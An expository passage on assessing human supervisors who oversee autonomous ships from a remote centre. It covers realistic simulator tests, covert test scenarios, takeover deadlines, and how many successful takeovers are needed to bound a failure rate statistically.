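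Another problem is that a candidate who enters a simulator for a one-hour examination knows that something will go wrong, so she will be more alert than on an ordinary night. Some airport X-ray machines test security staff during normal work by inserting images of fictional weapons into the scans of real bags. A remote operations centre could similarly add an imaginary ship to the supervisor's screens and have it occasionally get into trouble. The imaginary ship must be completely separate from the controls of the real ones. It would also take some of the supervisor's attention from real ships, so the centre needs a second person ready to step in. The supervisor might dismiss a real alarm as a test, so she should never be able to tell the two apart.

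Waiting time also has to be realistic. If the job involves four-hour night watches, some of the tests should take place in the fourth hour of a night watch, with the usual number of ships and rate of false alarms. Frequent problems make a test quicker, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A candidate who faces a bad plan in every second encounter will therefore probably do better than she would at work.

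Each takeover needs a deadline based on that situation's time budget. The assessor should record when the supervisor gives her first informed order and how far away the other ship passes. A correct order given after the deadline counts as a failure, and so does a hasty order that happens to work if she can't explain it afterwards.

A supervisor's test result applies to the combination of display, link, ship and number of other vessels she has to watch. Passing with one agile ferry doesn't show that she can manage six ore carriers. A software upgrade can also change which mistakes the ship makes, so at least part of the test should be repeated after a major upgrade.

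### How many successes are enough

Suppose supervisors pass such a test without a single failure. If their true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Needed takeovers, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
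| 8 | 31% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When there are many takeovers, dividing 3 by their number gives nearly the same answer. The Norwegian experiment had 56 runs. Even if all 56 had needed an intervention and every officer had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been one in 20. With one failure, it could have been as high as 8 percent. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take about 300 takeovers with no failures, or 473 with one.

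Whether a 5 percent failure rate is good enough depends on how often the ship needs help. If a ship has three shifts a day and needs a person to take over once every 20 shifts, it needs about 55 takeovers a year. At a 5 percent failure rate, nearly three of those would fail each year, compared with about one every two years at 1 percent. Many of these failures would do no harm because the other ship also takes action. But an authority that approves the ship after 56 takeovers without a failure can't rule out three failures a year.

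Three hundred tests that each follow a realistic four-hour wait take 1,200 hours in the simulator, or 150 eight-hour days. Situations in which the supervisor should leave the ship alone need a separate sample, although many of these can fit into the same sessions.

The takeovers should also come from many different people. If ten supervisors each do 30, the results are good evidence about those ten but much weaker evidence about other supervisors. An average can also hide one bad supervisor. If nine never fail and the tenth fails one time in ten, the group's failure rate is 1 percent, but the rate for the ships the tenth supervisor watches is ten times higher.

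No practical examination can establish a 1 percent failure rate for an individual. If a candidate has to succeed in all of eight takeovers, someone who fails 30 percent of takeovers would pass about one examination in 17, so the test screens out most very poor candidates. But someone who fails only 5 percent of takeovers would also be rejected in about one examination in three. Individual tests are useful for finding people who shouldn't do the job yet, but the evidence for a low failure rate has to come from a larger trial of the whole arrangement.

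Some of that evidence can come from ordinary voyages. The Code allows provisional certificates, with extra safeguards, for ships still under test. The supervisor ashore could make the decisions while the master stays on board and steps in only to prevent a dangerous mistake. With 55 needed takeovers per ship each year, six ships would produce 300 in about 11 months. For an accurate count, the system has to record the supervisor's decision before the master acts, and experts have to judge afterwards which takeovers were needed, including those that nobody attempted. The owner would also have to keep the recordings much longer than the Code's minimum of 30 days.
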